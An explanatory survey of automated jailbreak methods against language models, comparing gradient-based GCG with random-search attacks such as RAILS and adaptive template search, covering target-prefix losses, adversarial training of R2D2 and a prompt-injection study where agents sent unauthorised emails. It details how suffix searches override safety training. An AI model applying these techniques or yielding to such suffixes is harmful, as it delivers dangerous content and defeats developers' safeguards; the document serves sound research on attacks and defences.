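# Jailbreak attacks that work without gradients, and whether hiding gradients protects language models

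## What a jailbreak attack searches for, and what a gradient adds

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request its safety training should have made it refuse. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, usually as a role-play or some other pretext. Researchers have since built programs that search for them. Some use gradients, which are computed inside the model and show how a small change in each input number would change a score the attacker wants to lower. Others work by trial and error. They change the input, check the model's output, and keep the change if it helped.

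A developer can try to defend a model by keeping its internals secret, or by building it so that its gradients don't help an attacker. Both measures protect the model much less if attacks can work without gradients.

Researchers still usually measure new methods against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in July 2023 in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. In October 2026, *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* used GCG as the representative attack of its kind.

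### Refusal and its first few words

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for something dangerous. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, until it declines harmful requests.

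Much of a model's safety training can amount to getting the first few words of its reply right. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, and 96.1% of the replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the version of the model without safety training, which gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, and forced its replies to start with a refusal phrase. The rate of harmful answers fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the rate rose from near zero to over 50%. An attacker who can change how these models' replies begin can therefore avoid much of the effect of their safety training.

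It is less clear how far this holds for current models. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes moving from yes-or-no refusal to rewarding the model for how safe and helpful its whole output is. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models to refuse in three different ways and found that the method changes how a model computes refusal. None of the methods spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and leaving the behaviour easy to correct. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as concentrated in the first few output tokens, though it cites Qi and colleagues' 2024 work for this.

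### The target prefix

An automated search needs a numerical score to optimize. Whether the model complied is a poor score because almost every input the search tries will fail, and a long run of failures doesn't indicate what to try next.

The usual substitute is a target prefix: a few compliant opening words, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The attacker appends a string of tokens, the suffix, to the harmful request and alters it until the target prefix becomes a likely start to the model's reply. Write $x$ for the request, $s$ for the suffix and $y_1, \dots, y_H$ for the tokens of the target prefix. The loss, which the attacker tries to make small, is the negative log-probability of the prefix:

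$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y_1, \dots, y_H \mid x, s) = -\sum_{m=1}^{H} \log p(y_m \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

The sum appears because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and logarithms turn products into sums. If the target prefix has a probability of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8, and at 90% it is about 0.1. A suffix that raises the probability from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand still leaves the model refusing almost every time, but it lowers the loss by 2.3, which the search can use as a sign of progress.

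Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting the opening of an answer rather than a complete harmful one. A request has many possible answers, and fixing one of them may mean searching for text the model was never likely to write. A full answer also fits only one request, while they wanted suffixes that would work on many. But if the target is only the first word, a suffix could raise the chance of "Sure" by getting the model to drop the request and do something harmless. Repeating the request in the opening ties the agreement to what the attacker asked for.

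The prefix is still a stand-in for what the attacker wants, because a model can produce it and then refuse or say something harmless. A low loss therefore makes a jailbreak more likely but doesn't guarantee one. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds terms to the loss that penalise refusals and harmless continuations after the prefix.

### What the attacker can see

Whether an attacker can compute this loss, or its gradient, depends on access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels. It helps to split the lowest of them in two:

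- White-box access: the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, and can compute both the loss and its gradient. Anyone who downloads an open model has this.
- Score access: the attacker sees output probabilities but has no weights or gradients. The loss is still computable, one candidate at a time.
- Text-only access: the attacker sees only the written answers. There is no loss to compute, though the attacker can grade the answers, by hand or with another model, and search on the grades.
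- A bare "blocked or not blocked": the attacker learns only whether the system let the input through. Nasr and colleagues count this as a form of text-only access, but it is a much poorer signal, since a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt.

Researchers use different names for score access, the middle ground. Nasr and colleagues call it "black-box with logits" (logits are the raw scores behind the probabilities), while Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) call it "gray-box" in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*.

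An attacker who lacks the access an attack needs can also run it on a surrogate model whose weights are available and hope that the resulting suffix works on the target too. Secret weights therefore don't rule out a gradient attack, but the attacker has to rely on the suffix transferring from one model to the other.

### One step of GCG

GCG requires white-box access. In the original experiments, the suffix is 20 tokens long and starts as filler. The attack then repeats a short cycle of steps.

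The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and the loss depends smoothly on those numbers. The attack starts by computing the gradient, which is the slope of the loss at every suffix position. This takes a single backward pass, which works through the model's arithmetic in reverse. The attack then combines those slopes with the embeddings of all the tokens in the vocabulary to predict how every possible replacement at every position would change the loss.

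For each of the 20 positions, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens predicted to lower the loss most. It then creates 512 candidates, each by replacing the token at a random position in the current suffix with a random token from that position's shortlist. It runs the model on all 512 to compute their true losses and makes the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix. As published, the algorithm does this even when that candidate has a higher loss than the suffix it replaces.

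With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token swaps, and testing them all would take 640,000 runs of the model for a single step. GCG uses the gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute, to narrow these to 5,120 swaps, and then tests about a tenth of them.

The original budget for a single suffix against a single request is 500 steps of 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations, where an evaluation is one run of the target model on one candidate input. The 500 additional backward passes are a small part of the total computation.

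With this budget Zou and colleagues attacked two open models on 100 harmful requests, searching for a separate suffix for each. They succeeded on 99% with Vicuna-7B and on 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The older methods they ran for comparison are just as informative:

| Method | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 99% | 56% |

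GBDA and PEZ rely on gradients more heavily than GCG does, but they had almost no success. They adjust the suffix as if it were continuous, following the gradient, and then convert the result back into tokens. AutoPrompt uses the same gradient shortlist as GCG and also tests real swaps, but it tests swaps at only one position in each round, while GCG draws its candidates from all positions. When Zou and colleagues looked for one suffix that would work on many requests, AutoPrompt's suffix succeeded on 35% of unseen requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat and GCG's on 84%. Both had the same gradient information, so the gain came from how GCG chose which swaps to test.

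GCG still works on newer open models. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), since revised to cover models released up to February 2026, reports that it succeeded 77.9% of the time on Qwen3.5-4B with an eighth of the original budget. The rate fell to 30.5% with the model's reasoning mode on, which makes it write out its thinking before answering. Suffixes found on Qwen3.5 transferred poorly to closed models, succeeding 16.0% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, 4.1% on Gemini 3 Flash and never on GPT-5-mini.

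### Why the gradient is only a guess

A slope describes what happens after a very small move, and tokens don't allow small moves. An attacker can brighten a pixel in an image by a fraction of a percent. There is no token a fraction of a percent away from "house". Every swap is a jump from one embedding to another, and the gradient predicts its effect by extending a straight line from the starting point. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the current token, $e_v$ that of the candidate and $g_i$ the gradient at that position, the prediction is

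$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx g_i^{\top}(e_v - e_i)$$

The real loss surface curves, so the prediction gets less trustworthy as the jump gets longer.

A made-up example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose the suffix is one token long and each embedding is a single number $e$, a position on a line. Let the loss be $2 + (e-1)^2$, a bowl with its lowest point at 1. The current token sits at 0, where the loss is 3 and the slope is −2. There are three possible replacements:

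| Token | Position | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −1 | −0.75 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 3 | −6 | +3 |

B is the best swap, but the gradient ranks C first by a wide margin because C lies far away in the apparent downhill direction. C overshoots the bottom of the bowl and lands high on the far side, so an attack that relied on the gradient alone would pick C and get a worse result. An attack can avoid this by shortlisting B and C, evaluating both and keeping the better one, which is why GCG uses so much of its computation for testing.

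Xu and colleagues make the same point geometrically. GCG's score combines how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction and how far it jumps, so a long jump in a mediocre direction can outrank a shorter one in a good direction. Their attack filters swaps by direction first, then considers distance.

Li and colleagues tested the gradient's guess at ten points during an attack, comparing its ranking of 64 shortlisted tokens with their ranking by true loss. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the rankings scored 0.044. Penalising long jumps raised the score to 0.285. The test used a one-token suffix and covered only tokens the gradient had already shortlisted. It therefore shows that the gradient is a poor guide to the order of tokens within the shortlist, but not whether those tokens are better than the rest of the vocabulary.

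In a related task, the gradient seems to carry some useful information, though it is noisy. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) used GCG's estimate to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a small model, with no jailbreak involved. Among the swaps GCG proposed, those that helped were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, but the largest gains were concentrated near the top. Among tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, those the gradient favoured also helped more often. These results don't show whether such a weak signal is worth having white-box access for.

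### Success, judges and masked gradients

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains an answer that a judge considers harmful. The judge may be a person or a model, and the measured rate depends heavily on which judge is used. Early work often used a list of stock phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a set of strings such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". This rule counts gibberish as a success, and it counts a detailed harmful answer as a failure if the answer mentions in passing that the activity is illegal. Later judges assess what the answer says. Li, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, filter by refusal phrases,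 pass the remaining answers to a language model and then check the results by hand. The *Faster-GCG* experiments average graded scores from two model judges, so their "success rate" is a mean harmfulness score.

For this reason, success rates from different papers are hard to compare. GCG's rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat is 56% in the original paper, 43.9% in the comparison that Nurlanov and colleagues give, and 65.5% at full budget in *Faster-GCG*, which tries the ten lowest-loss suffixes for each request and counts the best. The papers also use different requests. A ten-point gap between attacks in separate papers may not show that either attack is better.

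A defence masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that break the model. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture can make a model mislabel it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "gradient masking" for a defence that "does not have useful gradients" for finding such pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a slightly more exact definition, in which the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest inputs that fool the model.

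Suppose a defence rounds the loss in the earlier bowl example to the nearest tenth, so that the smooth bowl becomes a staircase. The slope at the current token is now zero, so the gradient doesn't indicate which token to try. Token B still has the lowest loss of the three, and an attacker can find it by trying all three. A gradient attack would miss it and wrongly suggest that the model is robust.

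Real defences can mask gradients in several ways, often unintentionally, and researchers have developed tests for this. Rounding the loss fools only attackers who rely on gradients, so the value of masking depends on how well attackers can do without them. There are signs that they do quite well against language models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) examined attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Against a Qwen model, a version of GCG that picked its replacement tokens at random did about as well as the version guided by gradients.

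Do jailbreak attacks on language models need gradients? And does a defence that hides or obstructs a model's gradients protect the model, or does it only defeat the attack its designers happened to run?

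## Searching by random token swaps, with and without gradients

GCG uses its gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, and the rest of each step is trial and error. An experimenter can therefore remove the gradient without changing anything else by drawing replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. If the attack then gets much worse, the shortlist was helping.

Choosing swaps at random instead of by gradient may not make the search much worse. The best of 512 swaps drawn at random from the 640,000 possible ones will rank about 1,250th on average, which is in the top 0.2%. How much that helps depends on how many of the possible swaps lower the loss. If one in a hundred does, a batch of 512 will contain at least one of them 99.4% of the time. If only one in ten thousand does, the batch will contain at least one about 5% of the time, so most steps won't lower the loss and the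 gradient should matter much more.

### Random candidates in an improved GCG

Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on Llama-2-7B-Chat as a side experiment in *PAL*, a paper about attacking commercial models. They first built an improved version of GCG called GCG++. It never tries the same suffix twice, always fills its batch of 512 candidates (the original loses 5–10% of each batch to invalid ones), and can use a different loss.

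The most important change was adding a space to the start of the target prefix. Llama 2 strongly tends to start its replies with a space token, but GCG's usual target starts directly with "Sure", so the attack had to overcome this tendency as well as the safety training. This change alone raised GCG's success rate from 56% to 76% at 1,000 steps.

They then took the gradient out of GCG++ and drew its candidates at random:

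| Attack, after 1,000 steps | Source of replacement tokens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original GCG | Gradient shortlist | 56% |
| GCG with the space added | Gradient shortlist | 76% |
| GCG++ without gradients | Random | 78% |
| GCG++ | Gradient shortlist | 94% |

The fair test of the gradient's value is to compare the random version with GCG++, since both used the corrected target. GCG++ succeeded on 47 of the 50 requests and the random version on 39, a gap of 16 points. The true gap may be smaller, because a table in the paper's appendix gives GCG++ 88% at 1,000 steps, not 94%. The random version also beat the original GCG by 22 points, but that is weak evidence about gradients because the original lacked the corrected target. Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that "gradients are only moderately useful for GCG-style attacks", which seems about right for this model.

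An attack counted as successful in this experiment if the model wrote the target prefix word for word. No judge assessed whether a harmful answer followed, so the experiment is a good test of the search but a poor guide to how many requests the model would have answered.

### How RAILS searches

In January 2026 Nurlanov and colleagues published an attack that relies on random swaps throughout. They call it RAILS, for "random iterative local search". It needs score access only, and it uses no handwritten prompt. Against a single model it runs for 400 to 600 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

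1. Make 1,024 variants of the current suffix by swapping tokens at random.
2. Run the model on each variant and compute its loss.
3. Store every variant in a history, with its loss and the number of the round.
4. Make the variant with the lowest loss the new current suffix, even if the old one was better.

RAILS follows the same cycle as GCG but without the shortlist. It also uses a different loss and chooses its final suffix differently.

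The ordinary loss scores each token of the target prefix as if the model had already written all the earlier ones. A search can therefore make progress by raising the probability of "here is" after "Sure", even if the model would never write "Sure" in the first place. RAILS adds a loss that requires the model to match the prefix in order. Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the token the model itself would write at position $i$ if it always took the likeliest one. The loss for the $m$th token of the target is then

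$$\ell_m = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \neq y_i \text{ for some } i < m \\ -\log p(y_m \mid x, s, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large penalty, set at 100. Once the model departs from the target, every later token costs 100, however likely it would have been. RAILS minimises a mixture of this ordered loss and the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordered}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

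Suppose the target is three tokens, "Sure", a comma and "here", and the loss for each suffix is averaged over them. With suffix A, the most likely first token is "I". The model gives "Sure" a probability of only 1%, but if "Sure" were already there, it would give each of the next two target tokens 95%. With suffix B, the most likely first token is "Sure", at 50%. After "Sure", an exclamation mark is more likely than the comma, and the model gives the comma and "here" 5% each.

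| Suffix | Ordinary loss | Ordered loss | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.57 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| B | 2.23 | 34.6 | 31.3 |

A has the lower ordinary loss, although the model is still refusing. The ordered loss gives A 4.61 for "Sure" and 100 for each of the other two tokens. It gives B 0.69 for "Sure", 3.00 for the comma and 100 only for "here", so the mixture favours B. While the model refuses at the first word, the penalties on the later tokens don't change, and the first token counts ten times as much in the search as any other.

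Sitawarin and colleagues had already used a similar idea to save queries to a commercial model. Their loss discards a candidate as soon as its output diverges from the target earlier than the best candidate's does.

When the rounds are over, the history may hold some 600,000 suffixes. GCG would normally use only one, but RAILS selects 100: the 50 with the lowest loss, and the best suffix from each of 50 rounds chosen at random. The model answers the request in full with each suffix, and a classifier (a model trained to recognise harmful answers) grades the answers. Up to 20 of the suffixes that pass go on to the final test, which uses a separate classifier.

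The selection includes 50 random rounds because the suffixes with the lowest loss tend to be near-copies. If one of them gets the model to write the target prefix and then refuse, the others probably will too. Suffixes from other rounds have a slightly higher loss but fail in different ways. In Nurlanov and colleagues' comparison, choosing by loss alone gave a success rate of about 78% at the grading stage, and the mixed selection gave 86%.

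### The equal-budget test

The most useful experiment in the paper is a comparison on Llama 2 in which GCG and several versions of RAILS each had 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 45 ± 5% |
| RAILS core: random swaps only | 42 ± 4% |
| RAILS without the ordered loss | 77 ± 1% |
| RAILS with one final suffix | 78 ± 3% |
| Full RAILS | 80 ± 2% |

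The core version has no ordered loss and no selection from the history, and like GCG it submits a single suffix. The two attacks also have the same objective and number of evaluations, so comparing them isolates the effect of using the gradient to choose which swaps to test. GCG scored 3 points higher, which is less than either margin of error. With margins this wide, the gradient could still give an advantage of several points. An advantage as large as the 16 points in the *PAL* experiment is less likely, though the two tests measure success differently.

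Nearly all of the improvement from 42% to 80% comes from the selection at the end. Removing the ordered loss lowers the success rate by 3 points, and allowing only one final suffix lowers it by 2. Neither the history nor the grading depends on whether the search uses gradients. GCG also tests about a quarter of a million suffixes, and an attacker could save them and grade a sample in the same way. The paper doesn't report results for GCG with this selection, so the 35-point gap between full RAILS and GCG mostly reflects the advantage of checking the model's answers before choosing a suffix.

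That also applies to the version with one final suffix. RAILS picks that suffix after the model has given full answers to 100 candidates. In a direct attack, the target model gives those answers, so it faces more than one attempt.

GCG would probably gain from better selection too. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept GCG's gradients but changed how they divided its 500 steps. They replaced one long run with ten runs of 30 steps, continued the four most promising for 50 steps each, and chose the final suffix from all fourteen results. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%, and the search time fell from 471 minutes to 195. They selected on measures of loss alone, without a judge. They also sought one suffix to cover many requests, inside a fixed template, so their figure is close to RAILS's only by coincidence. But the size of the gain suggests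 that keeping several suffixes and choosing well among them helps a great deal, with or without gradients.

GCG's 65.5% on Llama 2 in the *Faster-GCG* experiments, which counted the best of ten suffixes, points the same way.

### The headline results

Nurlanov and colleagues give more prominence to a table covering five open models, in which RAILS comes first on four. Some of its rows are:

| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen | Baichuan2 |
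|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9% | 9.0% | 90.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% |
| Template-based random search | 82.0% | 95.0% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| RAILS | 90.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This table is weaker evidence than the equal-budget test. The figures for the other attacks come from two earlier papers, and at least some seem to have been measured on different requests. Every RAILS figure is a multiple of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests, but three of the borrowed figures (9.0%, 82.0% and 95.0%) can't be.

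If there were 41 requests, each one counts for 2.4 percentage points. Template-based random search, which alters a suffix inside a long handwritten prompt, beats RAILS on Llama 3 by less than one request, and RAILS beats it on Llama 2 by three or four. These differences are too small to rank the two attacks.

The gap between RAILS and GCG on Llama 3 is far too large for the choice of requests to explain. But RAILS had the advantage of its graded selection there too, and probably a bigger budget. Its 400 to 600 rounds of 1,024 variants come to 410,000–614,000 evaluations, compared with 256,000 in a standard GCG run. RAILS often needed fewer, with its first success coming after an average of 173 rounds on Llama 2 (about 177,000 evaluations), 61 on Llama 3, 22 on Qwen and 12 on Vicuna (about 12,000 evaluations). To stop that early, an attacker would have to check the model's answers during the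 search.

All five models date from 2023 or early 2024, so results on them may not apply to newer ones. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. It succeeded on 5.0% of one set of requests and none of another, so a random search that matched it there would also have failed almost every time. Their GCG was also weak on Llama 2, at 17.2% and 21.0%, so the low figures may partly reflect their settings. GCG did much better on the still newer Qwen3.5-4B in the *Faster-GCG* experiments. A jailbreak test comparing random with gradient-chosen candidates on newer models like these is still missing.

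Even if RAILS doesn't beat GCG, it can score the same string on several models with different vocabularies, which helps its suffixes transfer to closed models.

### Random candidates in prompt injection

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, from June 2026, does include a newer model, but the attack is a prompt injection (an instruction planted in material that an AI agent reads), not a jailbreak.

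The target was Qwen3-4B, acting as a tool-using agent in simulated office software and a simulated messaging service. The attack placed 15 tokens before the planted instruction and 15 after it, then altered them over 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step. The target prefix was a sentence in which the agent agrees to carry out the instruction. A program then checked whether the agent had carried it out, for example by looking for the unauthorised email, so these results don't depend on a judge's assessment.

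One version of the attack used the gradient to choose replacement tokens, as GCG does, and the other chose them at random. All other settings were the same.

| Measure | Gradient candidates | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | about 25% | about 33% |
| Tasks on which at least one of four attempts succeeded | about 50% | about 67% |

The researchers suggest that the loss surface here is so irregular that its local slope is little help in deciding where to search next, and they cite a similar finding from RAILS. Their result adds to the evidence from RAILS because it comes from a different research group and uses a newer model and a stricter measure of success.

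The gradient gave no visible help in this test, but one small model and 40 pairs of tasks are not enough to show that random candidates are better. GCG also worked badly in this setting. It succeeded only 23% of the time across all four of the study's environments, which the researchers blame on the instability of its search. Random candidates may match a gradient attack more easily when that attack is performing poorly.

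### Where the gradient still helps

The *PAL* ablation found its 16-point difference using roughly half a million evaluations per request. The same paper also compares attacks at 25,000 queries, about a twentieth as many. On Llama 2, a purely random search got harmful answers to 26% of requests, while the paper's main attack, which takes gradients from a surrogate model, got them to 48%. This gap can't be attributed to gradients alone, because the main attack also starts with a suffix already optimised on the surrogate and uses the surrogate to discard weak candidates. Still, it makes sense that guidance helps more when the attacker can test fewer candidates.

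The strongest evidence for gradients comes from *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents design new attack algorithms. To give the agents something to beat, the researchers ran 33 published methods, including GCG and RAILS, with the same amount of computation. By their costing rule, it would pay for something like 200,000 to 300,000 evaluations of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is close to the budget in the RAILS paper's own test. The task was to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model write ten tokens chosen at random. The table gives the loss that some of the methods reached, where lower is better:

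| Method | Uses gradients | Llama 2 | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO-Attack | Yes | 3.84 | 3.26 |
| GCG | Yes | 4.15 | 4.43 |
| Random search, without its template | No | 9.82 | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No | 11.11 | 13.01 |

RAILS made almost no progress on this task. The losses look like averages per token. If so, RAILS's loss was higher than the 10.4 that a model would score by guessing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. The ordered loss may have hurt RAILS's results, since it puts so much weight on the first token. But it can't be the main explanation, because the other random search used the ordinary loss and did almost as badly.

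Random swaps match GCG in one test and fail completely in another, most likely because the tasks differ in how common good swaps are. Chat models write "Sure, here is" all the time. Safety training makes that opening unlikely after a harmful request, but a great many suffixes probably make it likely again, and a few hundred random swaps will often include one that helps. A model would almost never write a string of ten random tokens. Very few swaps make that string more likely, so a search needs some way of finding them. *Claudini* also warns that a method can do poorly on random targets without being a weak jailbreak attack. Its results therefore don't contradict the equal-budget test on Llama 2, but they do show that the result of that test depends on the task.

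They also show that GCG is fairly easy for other gradient attacks to beat. Xu and colleagues' TAO-Attack uses the same gradient as GCG, but it reached a lower loss on average even without the parts designed for jailbreaking. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, the best attack designed by the agents in *Claudini* succeeded on 80% of 40 harmful requests, compared with 47.5% for the best published method. The agents could also draw on the gradient-free methods, but their best attacks all used gradients. A random search that matches GCG may therefore still do much worse than an attacker with the weights could.

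An attacker can get this help from an approximate gradient. Ciosek and colleagues used a simple linear formula to estimate the gradient from the model's internal activations, and ran GCG with that estimate in place of the exact gradient. On one set of requests, the attack succeeded 50.9% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B and 19.4% on Llama 2 with the estimate, compared with 49.4% and 17.2% with the exact gradient. These differences are within the margins of error. The attacker still needs the weights, both to read the activations and to compute the real gradients used to fit the formula. The paper didn't test GCG with random candidates, so its results don't show how much either gradient contributed. Its random baseline is a single random suffix with no search, which succeeded 5.9% and 8.1% of the time on the same two models. Still, the results suggest that a defence which only makes gradients less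 accurate would do little to stop GCG.

If the explanation about common and rare swaps is right, random search should work less well against a model whose training has removed most of the suffixes that work. Developers have trained models this way by running GCG during training and teaching the model to refuse the attacks GCG finds.

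## Random search against a model trained to resist gradient attacks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced R2D2, a model trained to resist gradient attacks, in *HarmBench*, a comparison of 18 attacks on 33 models. R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other model they ran it on. Later the same year, another group used an attack without gradients to make R2D2 answer all 50 harmful requests in their test. The models involved date from 2023 and 2024, but the case still helps show what can and can't be concluded when GCG fails.

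### Training on GCG suffixes

Adversarial training, in which a model is trained against live attacks, is very slow with GCG. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU to produce one suffix for a 7-billion-parameter model. They therefore kept a pool of 180 requests with half-finished suffixes, and each time they drew a suffix, GCG continued from where it had stopped.

They started from the base version of Mistral 7B, which has no chat or safety training, and repeated this loop 500 times:

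1. Draw eight requests, with their suffixes, from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each suffix against the current model.
3. Update the model so that, after those suffixes, the target prefix becomes less likely and a fixed refusal becomes more likely.
4. In the same update, train the model on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

Every 50 rounds they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied. With $t$ for the target prefix and $r$ for the refusal, the loss the training reduces is

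$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = -\log\bigl(1 - p(t \mid x, s)\bigr) - \log p(r \mid x, s) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}$$

The first term is about 4.6 when the model gives the target prefix a probability of 99%, and 0.01 when the probability is 1%, so it has a large effect only while GCG succeeds in making that prefix likely. The first two terms concern how the reply begins, and training applies them only to requests followed by a GCG suffix.

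### Results in HarmBench

Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it is a chat model built from the same base without the GCG training. The table also includes Llama 2, which had ordinary safety training. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request until the target complies, and AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve handwritten prompts.

| Attack | Uses the target's gradients | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B |
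|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | Yes | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| AutoDAN | No | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | No | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| PAIR | No | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | No | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

The training nearly stopped GCG but had little effect on TAP. GCG succeeded about one-sixth as often against R2D2 as against Llama 2, while TAP succeeded more than six times as often. These rates cover 400 requests, including 100 for copyrighted text, which none of the attacks obtained often. On the 200 plain harmful requests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time.

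R2D2 did learn to refuse. With no attack, Zephyr answered 83.0% of those 200 requests and R2D2 answered 1.0%. AutoDAN and the handwritten jailbreaks also did much worse against R2D2 than against Zephyr, although neither uses gradients. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested training on several kinds of attack at once.

Later tests gave consistent results for GCG but not for PAIR. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports a 40% success rate for PAIR against R2D2. *MixAT* (2025) reports 7.5% for PAIR, 15.0% for TAP and 0% for GCG, but also 45.0% for handwritten jailbreaks and 65.0% for PAP, which rewords requests using persuasion techniques. For 77.5% of the requests in *MixAT*, at least one attack succeeded. Each of these tests used only 40 requests, and results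 for PAIR and TAP depend on the model that does the rewriting, so I trust the general pattern more than any single rate.

### How the random search works

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, combined a handwritten prompt template with a very simple search. The standard template contains a set of rules telling the model how to begin and structure its answer, followed by the harmful request and a 25-token suffix. Only the suffix changes during the search:

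1. Replace a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
2. Run the model once and read the log-probability of a single compliant opening token, such as "Sure".
3. Keep the change if that log-probability has risen, and otherwise undo it.

Random search needs only score access. It tests one candidate suffix at a time and rejects any that scores worse than the current one, whereas GCG and RAILS test hundreds of candidates per step and may accept a worse suffix.

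Random search can get stuck, so the attack allows up to ten restarts of up to 10,000 iterations each. That is at most 100,000 evaluations per request, compared with 256,000 for a standard GCG run, and one restart was usually enough. The attack can also start from a suffix that already worked on an easier request, which Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer. With self-transfer, most requests took fewer than 200 iterations. That count excludes the search for the first suffix and the human work of writing the template, whose rules the researchers had tuned one by one on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

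They tested 50 requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, scored the answer 10 out of 10. Versions of the attack reached 100% on Llama 2 (all three sizes), Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, R2D2 and several less protected models, and 96% on GPT-4 Turbo. Probabilities weren't available for the Claude models, so the attacks on them used other methods.

The GPT-4 judge gave full marks to some Claude 2.1 replies that only repeated the template's empty outline. On R2D2, however, three other judges gave success rates between 96% and 100%, so the result there doesn't depend on GPT-4's leniency.

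### What the template and the search contribute

The paper's ablations show how much of the success came from each part. A dash marks a combination with no reported result:

| Model and template | Template alone | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, standard | 100% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B, shortened | 70% | 100% | – |
| GPT-4o, customised | 72% | – | 100% |
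| Gemma 7B, standard | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, standard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, standard | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| R2D2, standard | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, in-context | 90% | 100% | – |

On GPT-3.5 Turbo the template succeeded without any search. On the Llama models it never succeeded alone, and the attack worked only when random search was added. The template may still have helped there by bringing the models close enough to complying for random changes to succeed. None of the ablations ran the search without the template, so we can't tell whether the template helped. The purely random search in *PAL*, which used no such template, did worse on Llama 2, but the two experiments differ in other ways too.

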